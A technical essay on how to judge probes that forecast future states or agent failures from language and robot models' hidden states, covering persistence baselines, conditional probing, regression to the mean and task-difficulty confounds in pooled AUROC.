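*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) gives a simple example. A language model reads a series of numbers, and a probe on its hidden states predicts the next one. The researchers trained the probe on the model's own average forecasts but also scored it against the true next number. The probe's mean squared error was 0.056. Repeating the last number (persistence) gave 0.123, the average of the series so far gave 0.088, and a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth curve to the whole series, gave 0.072. The probe's skill is therefore 0.54 against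 persistence, 0.36 against the average and 0.22 against the Gaussian process.

The simplest addition to the reference is the number of steps. *Plans Fade Fast* asked an agent to state a plan early in each task. The paper then replayed the same actions and observations with and without the request and the plan in the model's history, and measured how much the hidden states differed. Averaged over 15 layers, this difference fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. On tasks not used for fitting, a quadratic function of the step count predicted the difference in one layer with an R squared of 0.575, and a linear probe on the hidden state reached 0.847.

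The probe removes 85% of the squared error relative to the average, and (0.847 − 0.575)/(1 − 0.575), or 64%, relative to the step count. The paper's own figure is 57%, calculated after first removing the step count's prediction. By either figure, the hidden state contains a good deal of information that the step count doesn't. But a quadratic may be a poor fit for something that changes so steeply at the start, and the average difference at each step would have been a stronger reference. This also may not be a forecast at all, because the hidden state and the difference seem, from the paper's description, to come from the same step. In that case, "later" means later than the plan, and the horizon is zero.

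*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) uses a more flexible version of the same reference. Its probes predict the outcome of an agent's run from hidden states after 1, 3, 5 or 10 turns. The baseline gets the number of turns, the position in the text and the logarithm of that position, which allows the forecast to change quickly early in a run and slowly later on. (The identity of the task can also predict the outcome, since agents fail at some tasks far more often than at others.)

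Text is a much richer source. Jung and colleagues, who predicted the types of coming events in stories, tried several predictors that used only what the model had written so far. For the next event in stories by Gemma, one of their four models, the average precision was:

| Predictor | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Frequencies of the event types | 0.473 |
| Length of the story so far | 0.590 |
| Word counts | 0.608 |
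| Embedding of the last three sentences | 0.653 |
| Embedding of the whole text so far | 0.673 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.754 |

The length of the story alone accounts for about 40% of the probe's advantage over the frequencies, presumably because different things happen at the beginning and end of a story. An embedding of the whole text, which is a vector that another neural network computes to summarise it, accounts for about 70%.

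The probe loses its lead over the text predictors for events further ahead. Over the next four events, its lead over the better of the two main text predictors was 0.081, 0.012, −0.014 and −0.022. Its lead over the frequencies in Gemma's stories was 0.282, 0.215, 0.181 and 0.160. The other three models differ in detail but follow the same overall pattern.

Jung and colleagues also altered a model's hidden states while it was writing. In OLMo, pushing the states in the direction that the probe associated with social events raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and pushing them the opposite way lowered it by 24 points. In Gemma, no strength they tried let them both raise and lower the share.

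### Giving both forecasts the same inputs

The comparisons so far are between a forecast from the hidden state and a reference forecast from something else. Even if the two do equally well, the hidden state may contain information that the reference lacks, because each forecast may be right about different cases. For example, the probes and text predictors of Jung and colleagues did about equally well two events ahead, but a forecast that used both might have done better than either.

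Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a direct test. They train one probe on the reference's inputs alone, and another on the same inputs together with the hidden state. What counts is the improvement:

gain = score(reference inputs + hidden state) − score(reference inputs)

This method neither credits the hidden state for information the reference already has nor penalizes it for lacking that information, which removes the lopsidedness of persistence. If the true present is among the reference's inputs, both probes get it, and errors in reading the present no longer matter. Probe A then has an error of 10% and a skill of 0. Probe C has an error of 7.8%, the same as probe B, and a skill of 0.22, provided that the combined probe can separate C's information about flips from its reading of the present.

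That proviso matters for linear probes. Suppose a hidden state signals that a door is about to move, but not whether it is open or shut. The signal should raise the forecast probability of "open" if the door is shut and lower it if the door is open. A weighted sum of the signal and the present state can't do both. If open and shut doors move equally often, a logistic regression will give the signal a weight of about zero, and researchers will conclude that the hidden state adds nothing. They can avoid this by fitting one probe to open doors and another to shut ones.

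Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on the grammar of English sentences. They used hidden states from RoBERTa, a language model with twelve layers, to predict each word's part of speech. Their reference was the vector that the network assigns to a word before taking the other words into account. When they simply subtracted the reference's score from the probe's, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already contained in the word's own vector had faded, while what the network had added from the context was still there. Something similar could happen in an agent. If later layers lose track of the present state but keep information about coming changes, a plain comparison with persistence would make it look as if they had lost their foresight. (Molinari and colleagues used OpenVLA's input embeddings as a reference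 for robot states, which is a comparison of the same family.)

A gain over the reference is only meaningful if the reference is a good forecast. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicted how sensitive a language model's answers about physics would be to misleading shortcuts. Combining all the predictors except hidden states gave an AUROC of 0.705, and adding hidden states raised it to 0.772. The 95% interval for this gain of 0.067 ran from −0.001 to 0.137, so the 135 groups of questions were barely too few to establish that there was any gain. One of the other predictors, a measure of the model's uncertainty, had an AUROC of 0.727 by itself. The combined reference was therefore worse than one of its own inputs, perhaps because it had too many inputs for so few cases. The forecast with hidden states beat the uncertainty measure by only 0.045.

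Economists have used a test of this form since 1969, when Clive Granger proposed a definition of causality between two series of measurements. The first series "Granger-causes" the second if adding the first's past to the second's own past improves forecasts of the second. In probing, the hidden states are the first series and the states of the world are the second. The term is misleading, because a falling barometer can improve forecasts of a storm without causing it. Likewise, a positive gain from hidden states doesn't show that the agent uses them to look ahead.

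The test also shares a weakness with the older test it is based on. If the records of the second series contain errors, the first series can seem to predict the second merely because it is a better guide to the second's true present value. This could easily affect probing studies in which a language model supplied the labels. When the language model mislabels the present state, a hidden state that encodes the correct one will improve the forecast even if it contains no prediction of the future.

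### Does history belong in the reference?

Adding the agent's whole history to the reference can make the test too strict. An agent's network computes its hidden state from its input, so everything in the hidden state was in some sense already in the history. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) showed that a network's representation of a sentence can't contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. This is information in Shannon's sense, which sets no limit on the computation needed to extract it. They concluded that probing for such properties may not be well founded.

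The same argument applies to forecasts. An observer with the full history and unlimited computing power could run a copy of the agent's network on that history, read off the hidden state, and so match any probe on it. Against that reference, the gain is zero for every network, even one that plans far ahead.

Hewitt and colleagues reply that measuring Shannon information isn't the purpose of probing. They rely on a different concept, usable information, from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. It depends on a chosen family of predictors, V, such as all linear probes. Let H_V(Y | X) be the best average logarithmic score that any predictor in V can reach for Y when it is given X (lower is better). The usable information that a hidden state h adds to a reference's inputs B is then:

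I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

Conditional probing estimates this quantity if the probes are evaluated with the logarithmic score. For the door, with its present state as B, the quantity is the gain over damped persistence in bits. Xu and colleagues show that if V contains only linear forecasts with a fixed Gaussian spread, the usable information in X about Y is R squared times the variance of Y.

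Unlike Shannon information, usable information can increase through computation. In Xu and colleagues' example, an encrypted message has the same Shannon information as the plain text, since one could in principle decrypt it, but a reader without the key can predict almost nothing from it. A network does something like decryption if it works out from a long history that its next edit will fix a bug. All the evidence was in the history, but a linear probe couldn't have extracted it from there. Conversely, a representation may contain much information in a form too nonlinear for a given family of predictors to use, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out.

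Whether history belongs in the reference depends on what the researchers want to know. Someone who wants to monitor an agent should include as much history as possible, along with the strongest text predictor available. If another language model can predict failures from the agent's log as well as a probe can, there is little reason to monitor the agent's hidden states, whether or not its network computed the same forecast.

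A strong text predictor can hide a network's anticipation. An agent's foresight comes mostly from its history, and if a second network draws the same conclusion from the same text, the probe shows no gain over the text predictor, even though both networks anticipate. This may have happened in the story experiments. The text predictors of Jung and colleagues used embeddings from a large commercial model, which may itself represent where a story is heading. A tie two events ahead could mean that neither representation contains more than the story's general drift, or that both contain a similar expectation of what comes next.

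The reference should use facts that an observer could record without forecasting, such as the present state, past states, recent actions and the number of steps. It should use the same kind of predictor as the probe, flexible enough to fit damping and trends. If the probe beats this reference, the network has turned its history into a forecast that these facts don't readily give. The agent's text is harder to handle, because agents often write down what they are about to do. If an agent has just written that it will delete a file, a probe that predicts the deletion might only be detecting that sentence. Adding word counts or a simple summary of the last few sentences to the reference would account for many such cases without relying on another network's predictions. A stronger text model can then provide a separate, harder test.

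## Predicting changes instead of states

Researchers can also build persistence into the label by training a probe to predict how much a gripper's height will change over the next ten steps, rather than the height itself. Forecasting no change then means predicting zero every time, which earns a score of zero.

Take the gripper from before, with present heights of 12, 19, 32 and 39 cm and later heights of 10, 20, 30 and 40 cm. The changes are −2, 1, −2 and 1 cm, and their squares add up to 10. Suppose a probe predicts changes of −1, 1, −1 and 1 cm. Its squared errors add up to 2, so its R squared on the change, measured around zero, is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. Adding the predicted changes to the present heights gives forecasts of 11, 20, 31 and 40 cm, which have exactly the same errors. Their skill against persistence is therefore also 0.8. In general, if d is the true change and d̂ the predicted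 change:

skill against persistence = 1 − (sum of (d − d̂)²) / (sum of d²)

On the heights themselves, the same forecasts have an R squared of 0.996, and "no change" has 0.98.

Standard software measures R squared around the average change instead of around zero, which gives 0.78 in the example. This R squared is never higher than the skill against persistence, and it can be much lower if the quantity drifts. If a file grows by about ten lines at every step, a probe that always predicts ten more lines has high skill against persistence but an R squared of about zero.

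Predicting the change also makes the comparison between a probe and true persistence fairer. The forecast is the true present plus the predicted change, so a probe can do well if it detects that the gripper is about to rise, even if it can't recover the gripper's height.

### How much of the change the present explains

A probe can still score well above zero by reading only the present value, because unusually high values tend to fall and unusually low ones tend to rise. For example, a robot arm at full stretch can't reach any further, so it will probably come back.

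For a stationary quantity with autocorrelation ρ, the present value alone explains (1 − ρ)/2 of the variance of the change, which is the skill of damped persistence over plain persistence worked out earlier. That is 0.5% at ρ = 0.99 and 50% at ρ = 0. The share is 50% at ρ = 0, even though the present then contains no information about the future, because the change is the future value minus the present value. When the two are unrelated, each contributes half the variance of the change, and the probe has access to the present value.

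Because ρ usually falls with distance, this share rises with the horizon, whereas foresight should become harder further ahead.

Medical researchers have run into the same problem. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes trials in which blood pressure fell most in the patients who started with the highest readings. People concluded that the drugs were more potent in those patients, but the relationship disappeared under a suitable analysis. Measurement error makes the problem worse, because a first reading that is too high by chance makes the recorded change too negative, even if the patient's true blood pressure stays the same.

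The same question came up in research on recovery from strokes. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* gives the general formula for the correlation between a starting value x and the later change y − x:

cor(x, y − x) = (kρ − 1) / √(1 + k² − 2kρ)

Here k is the standard deviation of the later values divided by that of the starting values. With k = 1, the squared correlation is (1 − ρ)/2. The formula also shows that the squared correlation can exceed one half. If robot arms start in scattered positions and finish close together, so that k = 0.5, the starting position explains 80% of the change even at ρ = 0. A negative autocorrelation has a similar effect. A pendulum will be on the opposite side half a period from now, so its present position explains all of the change.

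Researchers can keep the change as their target and remove this effect by using damped persistence as the reference instead of zero. If damped persistence explains 40% of the change and a probe explains 52%, the probe's skill is only 0.20.

### OpenVLA

Molinari and colleagues trained their probes on changes in this way. They used 400 episodes from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, with 100 from each of its four sets of tasks. At each step, OpenVLA converts the camera image into embeddings, one vector for each patch of the image, and the researchers averaged these into a single vector. The probes had to predict how this average would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps from the activations at one of four layers. The best R squared on test data was:

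| Task set | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.086 | 0.160 | 0.334 | 0.515 |
| Goal | 0.114 | 0.213 | 0.427 | 0.523 |
| Spatial | 0.137 | 0.246 | 0.465 | 0.621 |
| Object | 0.183 | 0.320 | 0.551 | 0.667 |

The scores rise with the horizon in all four sets and fall only after about 100 steps. The paper lists this improvement among its key results and attributes it to a higher signal-to-noise ratio. The arm barely moves between one frame and the next, so most of the difference between the embeddings is noise. Over 30 steps the movement adds up, while the noise in the two frames being compared stays about the same size. The researchers checked this with the Allan variance, a statistic engineers use to separate signal from noise in sensors such as gyroscopes. They found that noise dominated at one step and the signal grew from there.

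This is plausible, but regression to the mean would also produce a rising curve, and both effects may contribute. For a single stationary quantity, the present value would explain all of the "long" results if ρ were 0.83 at one step and −0.03 at 30. The second figure is believable, since the arm may be anywhere after 30 steps. The first seems too low for two consecutive frames, which the paper describes as very similar. But an embedding contains many quantities, and together they could explain more of the change in each one than its own present value does. For instance, the present image may show that the gripper has just reached a mug, which it usually then lifts.

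In a second study, *The Right Future for Action*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used 2,048 samples from LIBERO to train linear probes on three image-processing networks, none of which controls a robot. The probes used only each network's representation of the present scene to predict how that representation would change. R squared was 0.40 for one network, 0.15 for another and 0.13 for the third. So a probe can explain a good part of the change without access to any robot's plans. The share depends heavily on which representation defines the change, so comparing R squared between papers is risky.

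Molinari and colleagues included a control for this. They trained the same kinds of probe on the present embedding alone. Such a probe can learn regression to the mean and what usually happens next in similar scenes. The best probes on the activations beat the best probes on the embeddings at every horizon and in every task set, and most of the confidence intervals did not overlap. In an early version of OpenVLA, the embeddings sometimes did better, which suggests that the network learned something useful for the prediction during training. The evidence for anticipation is the margin over the embeddings, not the R squared of 0.515 or its rise with the horizon.

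One of several reasons to doubt that margin is selection. The score for the activations is the best of up to 16 candidates, which vary in layer (four options), in whether the probe is linear or nonlinear, and in whether it also gets the embeddings as inputs. The baseline score is the best of only two. If the researchers chose the winner on the test data, and all candidates were equally good with independent errors, the best of 16 would beat the best of two by about 1.2 standard errors. With the standard errors in the paper, this is at most about 0.02, so selection could explain a small margin but not a large one. In 12 of the 16 combinations of task set and horizon, the winning probe used both the activations and the embeddings. Comparing such a probe with one that uses only the embeddings is the kind of test recommended in work on conditional probing.

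Averaging over patches raises a more serious doubt. An average over the whole image loses much of the information about where things are. OpenVLA processes the patches before the researchers average its activations, so the activations may still contain the arm's position after the averaged embedding has lost it. The activations could then beat the baseline only because they describe the present better.

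The researchers also split the data chronologically, with the first 70% for training and the last 15% for testing, instead of splitting it by whole episodes. Depending on how they ordered the steps, frames from the same episode could end up in both sets. Their confidence intervals come from a block bootstrap, which also has to account for the similarity of neighbouring frames. OpenVLA receives only the current image, so its activations contain no direct record of how fast the arm is moving. A regression on the last few embeddings would include that information and might well predict better than the probes, especially one step ahead.

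### A robot model trained to predict changes

Molinari and colleagues looked for information about the future in a network that hadn't been trained to predict it. In *PonderPounce-WM*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a robot controller to make such predictions. (They are not the group that ran the story experiments.) A large model reads the instructions, demonstrations and history of a task about once a second and passes a summary vector to a smaller model that moves the arm. The researchers added three tokens to the large model and trained them to predict how features of the camera image would change over the next 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds.

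They then trained linear probes on 192 other episodes. They measured the explained variance around zero, so their scores are exactly skill against persistence:

| Hidden state | 0.5 s | 1 s | 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary vector, model not trained on the future | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Summary vector, model trained on the future | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Tokens that predict the future | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

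The values in all three rows increase with the horizon. They increase even for the model not trained on the future, so the trend reflects how image features behave over time at least as much as anything the training added.

The differences between the rows are more informative, because the episodes and the changes to be predicted are the same. A lower autocorrelation at longer horizons can't explain why the summary vector improves from 0.25 to 0.34 at one second. But the training may also have led the model to store the present image in more detail, since a forecast of the change from the present needs a good record of the present. The tokens' score at half a second is the hardest to explain by regression to the mean. For a single quantity it would require ρ = 0.22, and images half a second apart are normally much more alike than that. (If the probe recognises the scene, what matters is the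 correlation around that scene's own average, which is lower.)

Two further tests suggest that the predictions draw on more than the present image. When Jung, Choi and colleagues removed the earlier part of the episode from the model's input, the skill at one second dropped by 0.10 to 0.14, depending on the version of the model. They also checked whether a predicted change was closer to the true one or to the change at a nearby moment of the same episode. Predictions from the summary vector were closer to the true change 63% of the time without training on the future and 67% to 69% with it, while "no change" scored 51%. But the history could be helping only by showing which way things are moving. A regression on the present and recent image features would show how much of the skill remains after accounting for that. The researchers used features of the current image as a baseline for probes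 of past events, but report no such baseline for future changes.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Subtraction is less useful for labels such as "open" and "shut". For these, researchers can test whether the probe predicts transitions, the cases in which the state at step t+k differs from the state at step t. A hit is a transition the probe predicted, a miss is one it didn't, and a false alarm is a predicted transition that didn't happen. If there are more than two states, the probe must also predict the right new state to score a hit.

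Suppose the state changes in 100 of 1,000 cases. Probe B from the previous section predicts 40 of these changes and raises 18 false alarms. Compare it with two fixed forecasts and with a more eager probe that has 80 hits and 100 false alarms:

| Forecast | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy, all cases | Skill against persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never a change | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
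| Always a change | 100 | 0 | 900 | 10% | −8 |
| Probe B | 40 | 60 | 18 | 92.2% | 0.22 |
| Eager probe | 80 | 20 | 100 | 88% | −0.20 |

Persistence makes one error for every change. A probe avoids one of these errors with each hit and adds one with each false alarm, so for yes-or-no forecasts:

skill against persistence = (hits − false alarms) / number of changes

A probe therefore beats persistence only if it has more hits than false alarms. This is difficult when changes are rare, and a probe that fails can still be informative, as Finley's tornado forecasts were. When the eager probe predicts a change, it is right in 80 of 180 cases (44%), whereas changes occur in only 10% of all cases. Someone who wants to catch most failures might prefer it to probe B.

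Machine-learning researchers usually report precision (the share of predicted changes that happen), recall (the share of changes that the probe predicts) and F1, their harmonic mean. In the table's terms, F1 is 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms). It is 0.51 for probe B and 0.57 for the eager probe, so it ranks them in the opposite order from skill against persistence. Persistence never has a hit, so its F1 is 0. Any probe with at least one hit scores higher, so a positive F1 is no evidence that a probe is better than persistence.

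### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring a probe only on the cases in which a change occurred doesn't show whether it can tell changes from non-changes. Researchers may be tempted to do so because persistence is wrong about every transition, but on those cases a forecast of "always a change" is 100% accurate and probe B only 40%. Recall has this weakness when it is reported alone.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that the problem also affects forecasts of quantities. In its simulation, each outcome is the sum of a part that a forecaster can know and a larger part that nobody can. The best forecast is the knowable part. An "extremist" always adds 2.5 to that forecast, or two and a half standard deviations of the outcome. Over 10,000 cases, the mean squared error is 0.67 for the best forecast and 6.96 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes,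 however, it is 2.12 for the best forecast and only 1.61 for the extremist. The paper concludes that "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy" if people judge forecasters only after disasters.

The problem comes from selecting cases by their outcome. Lerch and colleagues point out that selecting them by the forecast doesn't cause it, and neither does selecting them by anything else known when the forecast is made. For example, researchers can limit a door probe's test to moments when the agent is standing next to a door, but not to moments just before the door moves.

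Researchers who care most about large changes can give them more weight when scoring forecasts. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) divides a score such as the squared error into parts, one of which emphasises extreme values, and averages that part over all cases. This average still penalises a forecaster who predicts an extreme that doesn't happen.

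### Static and dynamic transitions

Another solution is to report separate scores for cases where the state changes and cases where it stays the same. Researchers have done this for language models that simulate environments. Those tests score the models' written answers rather than their hidden states, but it still matters how well a forecast of "no change" would have scored.

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the complete state of a text game and an action, and asked for the next state. They called a transition static if the state stayed the same and dynamic if it changed. Given rules written by people, GPT-4 got 59.9% of the dynamic transitions and 63.5% of the static ones right when it wrote out the whole next state. When it listed only the differences, accuracy fell to 51.6% on dynamic transitions and rose to 73.9%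 on static ones. Listing differences makes "no change" very easy to write, which may have shifted the answers in that direction. The shift was larger for changes that the environment makes by itself, as when a cup fills under a running tap. There, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 92.3% on static transitions and fell from 38.6% to 22.2% on dynamic ones, so either figure alone would give a false impression of the new format.

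Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *RLVR-World*, trained a much smaller model on the same games with reinforcement learning:

| Model | Unchanged | Changed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before reinforcement learning | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

The small model scores close to GPT-4 overall, but mostly because it is better at recognising when nothing changes. The three columns also imply that about 59% of the test cases were unchanged. Always copying the present state would therefore have scored about 59% overall, assuming it also got the game's reward right. Against that reference, the small model has a skill of 0.10 and GPT-4 has 0.14. Wu and colleagues avoided the problem in a second experiment, on web pages, by scoring only the list of items that changed. Reinforcement learning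 raised precision from 49% to 73% and F1 from 50% to 65%.

Later models still do much worse when the state changes. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from leading companies without extended reasoning. Each model saw the full state of a simulated system and the code of the tool the agent was calling. When the call changed nothing, the models predicted the next state correctly in 97% to 100% of cases, and persistence would get 100%. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right in 22% of cases with one or two changes and 4% of those with seven or more. These low figures may overstate the models' weakness, because the whole state has to match exactly and can include values, such as the time on a clock, that a model can't always work out from its input.

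### Gains that never come

Leaving out cases where nothing changes can also make a forecaster look better than it is. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave language models the first part of a record, such as a neural network's falling loss during training, and asked them to forecast the rest. Their skill score compares the models' absolute error with the error of a persistence forecast, which repeats the last value.

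The models did well on loss curves, where GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of 0.66. But loss usually falls during training, so persistence is easy to beat. A program that only fits curves to the numbers had a skill of 0.62, and measured against that program, GPT-5.6 Sol's skill is about 0.1.

The researchers also tested the models on the progress of AI agents that do research. An agent's curve shows its best score so far, which stays flat for long stretches and occasionally jumps. Given the first 5% to 20% of a single run, no forecaster beat the prediction that the score would stay at its last value, across the eight data sources with complete records. GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of −0.11 and Claude Opus 5 had −0.05, and both confidence intervals included zero.

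Even these figures leave out some of the models' worst forecasts. In about a hundred test cases, the agent never improved after the forecast began. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted a gain in 81% of them and Claude Opus 5 in 85%, compared with 25% for the curve-fitting program. The skill score excludes these cases because it divides by persistence's error, which is zero when nothing changes. Zhao and colleagues disclose this and report the false alarms separately. But the exclusion depends on the outcome, and it removes exactly the cases in which persistence is perfect. Averaging the errors over all cases before dividing would keep them in, although the researchers would first have to put the different sources on a common scale.

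## Differences between tasks that look like foresight

Researchers usually test a probe on runs of many tasks and combine the results into one score. Because some tasks are much harder than others, a predictor that is given only the task, and nothing about what the agent has done so far, can get a high score for predicting which runs will fail. Even a probe that beats persistence may do so because it detects which task the agent is attempting.

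### Two islands

Weather forecasters face the same problem when they combine places with different climates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine an ocean planet with two small islands where day-to-day forecasting is impossible. Temperatures vary at random around an average of α on one island and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The best anyone can do is learn how often each island's temperature is above zero and forecast that probability every day.

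If α is 1.28, the temperature is above zero on 90% of days on the warm island and 10% of days on the cold one. Forecasting these probabilities gives a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Across both islands, the temperature is above zero half the time, so the base-rate forecast is 50% and scores 0.25. The skill score is 1 − 0.09/0.25, or 0.64, and the AUROC is 0.90, even though nobody on either island can tell in advance which days will be warm. In a simulation of 40,000 days per island, Hamill and Juras found that three common scores all rose as the islands' average temperatures moved apart. When the islands are very different, good and mediocre forecasts both look nearly perfect, so it is also hard to compare forecasters.

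The effect can be large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored forecasts of heavier winter precipitation in the United States using a measure that discounts hits expected by chance. The score was about 0.415 when they combined the whole country, but about 0.28 when they scored six groups of places with similar climates separately and averaged the results. They recommend first checking that a forecast of each place's long-run frequency gets a skill of zero.

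### Comparisons within and between tasks

A predictor can score well across an agent's runs by knowing only how often the agent fails each task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. An agent attempted two tasks from the Django web framework ten times each. It solved django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. A predictor that ignores the run itself and outputs the task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs.

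AUROC compares every failed run with every successful one. There are ten of each here, which makes 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the failed run comes from the harder task and the successful one from the easier task, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair the tasks are reversed, so it ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 18, both runs come from the same task and have the same score, so each pair counts as half. The overall AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90, but within each task it is exactly 0.50.

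The general formula separates the two kinds of pair:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

Here w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task. In the example, w is 0.18 and the cross-task AUROC is 81/82. The within-task AUROC is an average over tasks, weighted by their number of pairs. A task with five successes and five failures has 25 pairs, while a task with nine successes and one failure has nine.

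As the number of tasks grows, w becomes very small. If every task has the same number of attempts, w can't exceed 1 divided by the number of tasks. In the corpora for which the study reports w, more than 99.93% of the pairs compare different tasks or different models.

A pooled AUROC well above the within-task AUROC is evidence that a predictor relies on task difficulty. A small w alone is not, because a probe that perfectly predicted which runs will fail would also rank runs of different tasks correctly, and its pooled AUROC would be 1. Researchers who run each task only once can't compare the two AUROCs. Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that w is then zero, and even a very high pooled AUROC can't show that a probe detects anything about the individual attempt.

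Combining different models causes a similar problem. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) examined the results of 497 agents on 17 benchmarks. A predictor that used each agent's ability but treated every task as equally difficult still had an AUROC of 0.715. Within-task AUROC therefore has to compare runs of the same task by the same model.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

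*Disentangling Task Difficulty* used five sets of runs in which models attempted the same tasks several times. The last two sets are Silva and colleagues' coding-agent runs.

| Runs | Models | Number of runs | Tasks | Mixed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Three Llama-3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 22.0% |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 27.6% |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 21.9% |
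| Laguna | Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 40.6% |
| Qwen | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,000 | 500 | 34.8% |

The last column shows the share of model-task combinations with at least one success and one failure. The other combinations have only one outcome, so they don't contribute to the within-task AUROC.

The researchers first scored each run by how often the same model had failed in its other attempts at the task. This predictor, which they call a difficulty oracle, does not examine the run itself. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.974 on SWE-rebench. Published failure predictors that examine the run often have reported AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. However, difficulty alone gives a within-task AUROC of 0.500, because it is the same for every attempt at a task.

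The researchers then trained predictors on the agent's behaviour in its first few turns, including the length of its messages, its errors, its repetitions and the words it used. On the SWE-agent runs, the results were:

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
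| Difficulty only | 0.945 | 0.500 |

So the behaviour does contain information about the individual run, but most of it comes late. Some of the increase in within-task AUROC could arise because short runs drop out, since fewer than half of all runs remain at 20 turns. But among runs that lasted at least ten turns, it still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

On SWE-rebench, by contrast, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 up to the twentieth turn, while the pooled AUROC stayed at about 0.66. The difference may have to do with the models. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, failures were harder to predict for stronger models. The within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. These figures come from only 1,000 pairs, about 60 per model, so the individual values are very uncertain.

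Existing monitoring systems did no better early on. Before the agent had done anything, one of them, EarlyEval, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench, but its within-task AUROC was necessarily 0.500. After one step, the within-task AUROC was still between 0.49 and 0.52.

The study also found that information about the future can leak into such tests. Some researchers make predictions after a set fraction of a run, such as the first 25%, but nobody can locate that point until the run ends. Because a run's length helps to predict failure, a checkpoint based on that length contains information about the outcome. Another monitor, Automata, scored 0.630 at the 25% mark and 0.566 at a fixed turn where it had seen about as much of the run.

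### Hidden states

An agent's hidden states might contain information about failure that its behaviour doesn't yet show. To test this, the researchers replayed the Laguna and Qwen runs up to the end of turn 1, 3, 5 or 10. They took the hidden state at the last token the agent had written, from layer 10, 20, 30 or 40, and trained a linear probe on it to predict whether the run would fail.

The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. After correction for multiple tests, no combination of layer and turn was significantly better than chance for Laguna, and only one was for Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.551. For Laguna, the study's baseline of turn count and text position had a pooled AUROC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best probe's at every turn, but its within-task AUROC was only about 0.50. The probes worked properly, since they recovered the length of the run and the code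 repository very accurately.

For Laguna, the within-task AUROC was 0.513, with a standard error of 0.0193. At the usual significance threshold, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a true value of 0.5 + 2.80 × 0.0193, or 0.554. The researchers conclude that they can rule out values of about 0.554 or more. The test would miss an effect of that size one time in five, but the 95% interval around the measured score, about 0.475 to 0.551, supports much the same conclusion. A true value of 0.53 remains quite possible.

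The researchers excluded Laguna runs above 16,000 tokens to save memory, which left 142 of its 203 mixed tasks. Silva and colleagues report that the median run in their whole dataset had 36,000 tokens, so the excluded runs may have been numerous and different from the rest.

The probes also learned from many tasks at once, so most of what they could learn was which tasks are hard. Small errors in their estimates of difficulty may hide a weak signal about the individual run. Training on comparisons between runs of the same task might reveal more. The researchers tried this with behavioural features on the SWE-agent runs, and the within-task AUROC after five turns was still only 0.547.

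Work on mathematical reasoning has produced similar results. Bulut closely reconstructed a published probe that predicts, from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning, whether its answer will be correct. The data included 256 attempts at each of 128 problems, so Bulut could compare attempts at the same problem. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, but within the 22 problems that had enough correct and incorrect answers it was 0.496, about chance (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527). When Bulut subtracted each problem's average from the hidden states before training, the within-problem AUROC was still at chance after four tokens but reached 0.556 after 32. Much of the signal came from three problems with few failures. In two of them, the failed attempts were only a sixth to a quarter as long as the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

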